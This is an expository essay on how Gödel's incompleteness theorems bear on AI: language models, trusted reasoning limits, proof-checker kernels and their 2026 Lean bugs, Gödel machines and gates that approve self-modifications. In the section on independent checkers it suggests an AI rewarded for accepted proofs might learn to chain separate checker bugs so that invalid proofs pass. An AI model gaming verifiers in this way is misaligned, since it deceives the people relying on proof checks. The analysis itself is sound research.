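The machine with the valve acts only on what it proves in a fixed theory. Gödel's second theorem applies to that theory if it is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, has axioms that a program can recognise, and contains everything that follows from them. Engineers rarely build AI systems this way. The logic of a proof checker meets these conditions, but a language model does not. Whether the theorem applies to an agent that rewrites its own code depends on how the agent decides which changes to make.

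### Language models

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) contrasts formal proof, as Hilbert defined it, with what a neural network does. The network applies a long series of matrix multiplications to numbers, and nobody can read an explanation of its answer from the matrices. Nothing in this computation has to correspond to an axiom or a rule of inference.

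To apply Gödel's theorem to a model, we first have to extract a theory from it. Suppose we fix the prompt and the way of choosing the output, ask the model whether each arithmetical sentence is true, and list the sentences it affirms. A program can check whether a sentence is on this list, but the list may not contain everything that follows from it, because the model may affirm P and P → Q and still deny Q. If we add all the consequences, a single contradiction among the answers makes the resulting theory inconsistent, and the theorem applies only to consistent theories. A model can also print "my answers are consistent" without violating the theorem, which limits only what follows from axioms.

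Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, says that nobody had to build self-reference into language models, apart from instructions that tell a model about its role. The models learned to talk about themselves in the same training that taught them to talk about plate tectonics, although Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had led many readers to expect self-reference to be central to intelligence. The lack of built-in self-reference would not by itself exempt the models from the theorem. As Aaronson notes, nobody built self-reference into ZFC either, and ZFC can still prove theorems about itself.

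"Consistent" could mean several things for a language model. The weakest is that the model never affirms both a sentence and its negation. A model could meet this condition while affirming P, P → Q and ¬Q, which are contradictory only when taken together. In logic, consistency requires that no contradiction follow from all the answers combined. A search can show that a model fails this test but can never show that it passes. Another sense is that the model gives the same answer to questions that mean the same thing.

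### Equivalent questions

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) say that a system reasons consistently if it answers a problem correctly however it is stated. For example, it should name the taller of two people whichever way the question presents their heights. By this definition, a system that always gave the same wrong answer would not be consistent.

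In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments with dosage rates a₁ and a₂, in the shortest total time. The patient should spend all the time on the treatment with the higher rate, or divide it in any way if the rates are equal. A question may specify a rate by describing a program that computes it to any desired accuracy. For certain collections of such problems, there is an AI that is always right if it receives only one particular wording of each problem. But any AI that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording gives infinitely many wrong answers.

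A short construction shows how this can happen. Let a₂ be 1/2, and describe a₁ by a program that keeps returning 1/2 while it runs the AI on this same question. Once the AI has answered, the program shifts a₁ slightly up or down, making the AI's answer wrong. The shift is too small to conflict with the approximations the program has already given. The question has to contain the AI's program. For programs in MATLAB, Bastounis and colleagues can write down a trillion failing questions, each at most 3,312 characters longer than the AI's program.

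They also show that no checker, even a randomised one, can recognise the wrong answers on all inputs with probability above one half. Their remedy is to let the AI answer "I don't know". Given a time limit, a suitable AI either returns a correct answer with a correct explanation or gives up. If the problem has only one solution, the AI always finds it when the limit is long enough.

The construction above uses only the fact that a program can run another program and react to its output, so it does not involve non-standard models. The assumptions fit real systems poorly, because chatbots can decline to answer and their users do not ask questions that contain the chatbot's complete program. The theorem shows that a system that always answers must make some errors, but it implies nothing about how often a chatbot errs on ordinary questions.

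### Accurate systems and the people who trust them

A system that may decline to answer could avoid every error. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that a system that never errs cannot reason at human level if it is also trusted, which they define as being assumed accurate. A system reasons at human level if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has some chance of giving the solution.

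Suppose that a system A judges whether programs always halt, and A itself always halts and uses no randomness. Let G be a program that asks A about G. If A answers that G always halts, G runs forever; otherwise, G halts at once. If A is accurate, it cannot answer that G always halts, so G halts. People who assume that A is accurate can prove that G always halts, but A never gives that answer.

The full version drops the assumptions about A. Here G receives a program P and a record T of a run of A, and checks whether T is a genuine record in which A declares that P always halts.

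1. If T is such a record, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns something different from P's result. If A is accurate, P halts, so G halts too.
2. If T is not such a record, G halts at once. So if A is accurate, G halts on every input.
3. If A ever declared that G always halts, there would be a record T of this. On the input (G, T), G would have to return something different from its own result, which is impossible.

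People can use the assumption that A is accurate in a way that A cannot. If A inferred from this assumption that G always halts, and gave that answer, then G in the first version would run forever and A would be wrong. One could build a similar program around a person's answers, and that person could not answer correctly about it either. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore distinguish their result from the Lucas–Penrose argument.

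In the first version, the advantage does not last, because once A has declined to answer, anyone can run G and see it halt, and another program can confirm the result. In the full version, no single run is enough to confirm the claim, since it concerns every input.

The proof relies only on computability. Non-standard models become relevant if A is a theorem prover that searches PA for proofs that programs always halt. The claim that G always halts is then true but unprovable in PA, so it is false in some non-standard model.

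Whether the theorem constrains real systems depends on how literally one takes its definitions. Today's language models are not accurate under these definitions, because a single wrong answer makes a system inaccurate. Failing to solve even one problem also means that a system does not reason at human level. The theorem therefore allows a system that is accurate, trusted and better than people at everything except questions about programs built around it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for calibrated systems. If such a system gives programs a 70% chance of halting, about 70% of them should halt. Calibration is closer than perfect accuracy to what designers could expect of a real system.

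### Proof checkers

The logic of most proof assistants meets the theorem's conditions, because it contains arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms. If the logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency sentence. This seldom matters in use, because the proof checker checks each step of a proof and never has to conclude P from □P. Users have more reason to worry about bugs in the checker.

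Harrison addresses this worry in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, for a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of code, can create theorems. The rest of the system may contain mistakes without producing invalid theorems, because it can only call the kernel to apply the rules of inference, the axioms and the principles of definition.

Small kernels can still be wrong. Earlier versions of HOL allowed some faulty definitions, and some versions failed to rename variables when they needed to. For example, a function may take a truth value called x and return a different variable, also called x, of an unspecified type. If the kernel sets this type to "truth value" without renaming one of the variables, the function returns its own input. Mistakes like this can lead to a contradiction.

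Harrison wanted HOL Light to verify its own kernel. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in HOL of Con(HOL), so he proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL with an additional axiom, I, proves Con(HOL).
- HOL proves the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity.

For the second result, he interprets HOL's basic type of individuals as a set with one element, and the type of truth values as a set with two. All the function types built from these are finite, so they fit inside the infinite set that full HOL provides. Once the axiom of infinity is included, the individuals need an infinite set, and the other types need the set of its subsets, the set of subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough for all of these, so the axiom I supplies one. This is a modest assumption, since ordinary set theory proves such a set exists. Fallenstein and Kumar, who built their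 reflection principle for HOL on this work, need a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

The second result is useful even though people use HOL with the axiom of infinity. Almost all the implementation bugs in versions of HOL involved renaming variables, and these bugs lead to a contradiction whether or not the axiom is present. A consistency proof for the weaker system therefore protects against them. It doesn't rule out a contradiction caused by adding the axiom of infinity, but few users of HOL fear one.

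A bug in HOL Light could also have let a false consistency proof through. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug unnoticed elsewhere would show up in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, a program with a very different structure. The verification covers only a hand-written model of the kernel, without the principles of definition, and assumes that the compiler, the operating system and the hardware work. Kumar and others later added the principles of definition and verified an implementation of a similar kernel.

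### Lean in 2026

Lean, the proof assistant that checked many AI-written proofs in the autumn of 2026, also has a small kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels for it, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, the difference can expose a bug that would have gone unnoticed with either one alone.

Lean's logic is much stronger than HOL. Logicians have proved it consistent on paper, assuming that ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals is consistent. According to the POPL conference abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody had formalised the soundness proof by January 2026. The Lean4Lean project is working on the main theorems about the logic and has written a complete checker in Lean, which lets people prove facts about the checker in Lean itself. This work has already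 exposed one soundness bug.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel prove anything, though such a program already had cruder ways of doing this. Six days later, they fixed a more serious bug, which affected even comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest. In certain definitions, the kernel dropped some parameters without checking them, so an argument of the wrong type could go undetected.

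A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture used this second bug. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1.) The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that the kernel bug was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Lean has since fixed further kernel bugs, some of which also affected comparator unless users ran an external checker.

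Independent checkers protect well against accidents, because two programs seldom contain the same mistake. They protect less well against someone who finds a different mistake in each program and combines them in one proof. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might learn to do this.

The number of proof checkers has grown, and in late November 2026 Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of checkers, had 36 entries. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones, while nine other entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The fastest entry checked Lean's main mathematical library in about a minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel, so running a second checker can add little computing time.

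Users also have to check what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and here the list included an extra axiom, which assumes that the result of compiled code is correct. Proving Lean's logic consistent would not have prevented any of these failures, because the faults were in the programs.

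### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) meets the theorem's conditions by design. It starts with some policy for acting and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware (for example, how a processor's instruction pointer advances from one step to the next), its initial code, its rewards and what it knows about the environment. It rewrites its code only if it can prove that doing so is better than continuing the search. That comparison includes every rewrite it might find later, so Schmidhuber calls any rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, given the axioms.

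Schmidhuber accepts that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful. This does not worry him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But his reply overlooks the case where the missing premise is that the machine's own axioms are sound. The designers may believe the axioms are sound for reasons outside the theory and approve a rewrite on that basis, while Löb's theorem prevents the machine from doing the same.

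Later systems replace the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and others presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Self-modification without proofs is older than the Gödel machine. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that changed its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to judge the results. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber developed a method that undoes self-modifications unless they lead to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

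An agent that relies on tests needs no theory of its own, so neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's is an obstacle. But it has no guarantee beyond the situations that somebody tested. A proof that the valve never opens under pressure would cover every situation that the axioms describe.

### Programs that approve updates

An agent that tests its changes still needs something to decide which ones to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gate and proves a limit on what it can do. The paper treats agents as programs and gives each program p a true score J(p), which may be impossible to compute. A gate V is a program that takes the present agent p and a proposed successor q as input, and always halts with a decision on whether to accept q. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

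No gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Take a present agent p that outputs 0, and a candidate q that has access to its own code and contains a copy of the gate.

1. On the input 0, q works out V's decision about replacing p with q.
2. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no improvement, so V is not sound.
3. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is an improvement, so V is not complete.

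Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical and that this first result is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. They extend the result by showing that a gate also fails if it only has to find one improvement among a series of proposals, or if it is randomised and allowed to err up to a third of the time. They formalised the first two results in Lean, along with a positive one, which is that a gate that scores behaviour only up to a time limit and considers finitely many proposals can try them all and be right about the limited score. Even then, a series of updates can raise the limited score every time while the true score falls.

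The proof uses only computability. If V rejects q, then q halts with output 1, and PA can prove this by retracing the computation. The gate therefore misses an improvement that is provable in PA, because it has to stop and decide before it can find the proof.

Designers who care mainly about safety can accept an incomplete gate. A gate that accepts an update only with a valid proof in a sound theory is sound, but it rejects some good updates. The candidate q is also artificial, since a real test would impose a time limit, and q might exceed it while simulating the gate. The result about falling true scores is closer to practice, because every real test measures only part of what its designers care about.

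### Reasoning about a finite world

The Gödel machine's axioms include arithmetic, which has infinitely many numbers. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that an agent does not need infinitely many numbers. He uses a physical estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years, so it has at most 2^(10¹²⁴) possible states. An agent that has to prove that its actions serve its goals could therefore use a theory with finitely many objects.

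In such a theory, "for all x" abbreviates a finite series of statements joined by "and", and "there is an x" a finite series joined by "or". One can compute whether a sentence is true by writing out each series. The set of all sentences true of a given finite structure is therefore consistent, complete and decidable. It also has only one model, apart from relabelling, so there are no non-standard numbers. Con(T) concerns infinitely many possible proofs, and Hibbard argues that a finite theory cannot express it. He adds that an agent may work through a proof too long for its memory, so some statements it can prove have no proof with a code. He concludes that the agent avoids the Löbian obstacle.

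Hibbard is right that such a theory does not meet a condition of Gödel's theorem. Willard's systems that omit the axiom that every number has a successor also fail to meet one. But the agent cannot write out a series with 2^(10¹²⁴) members. Hibbard accepts this, and lets the agent describe its world by equations and procedures and search for ordinary proofs from them. These axioms are consistent if they are true of the finite structure, but a mistake in one of them can make them inconsistent. Hibbard replies that they have to be verified like any algorithm. The agent's designers would then have to check for themselves that the axioms are consistent, which a consistency proof was meant to show.

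The problem of approving a successor also arises when proofs are limited in length. The agent would like to know that if its successor finds a proof that fits in the successor's memory, the conclusion is true. Pudlák studied bounded claims of this kind for theories that contain arithmetic, and their proofs have to get longer as the bound increases. An agent may therefore lack the space to approve a successor with a far larger memory.

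A finite world removes the difficulty with promises that have no deadline, because time has a last step. Suppose that step comes in a trillion years. If the agent's axioms are consistent and strong enough to settle every finite computation, and the agent proves that the reactor's cooling will eventually start, then the cooling will start within those trillion years.
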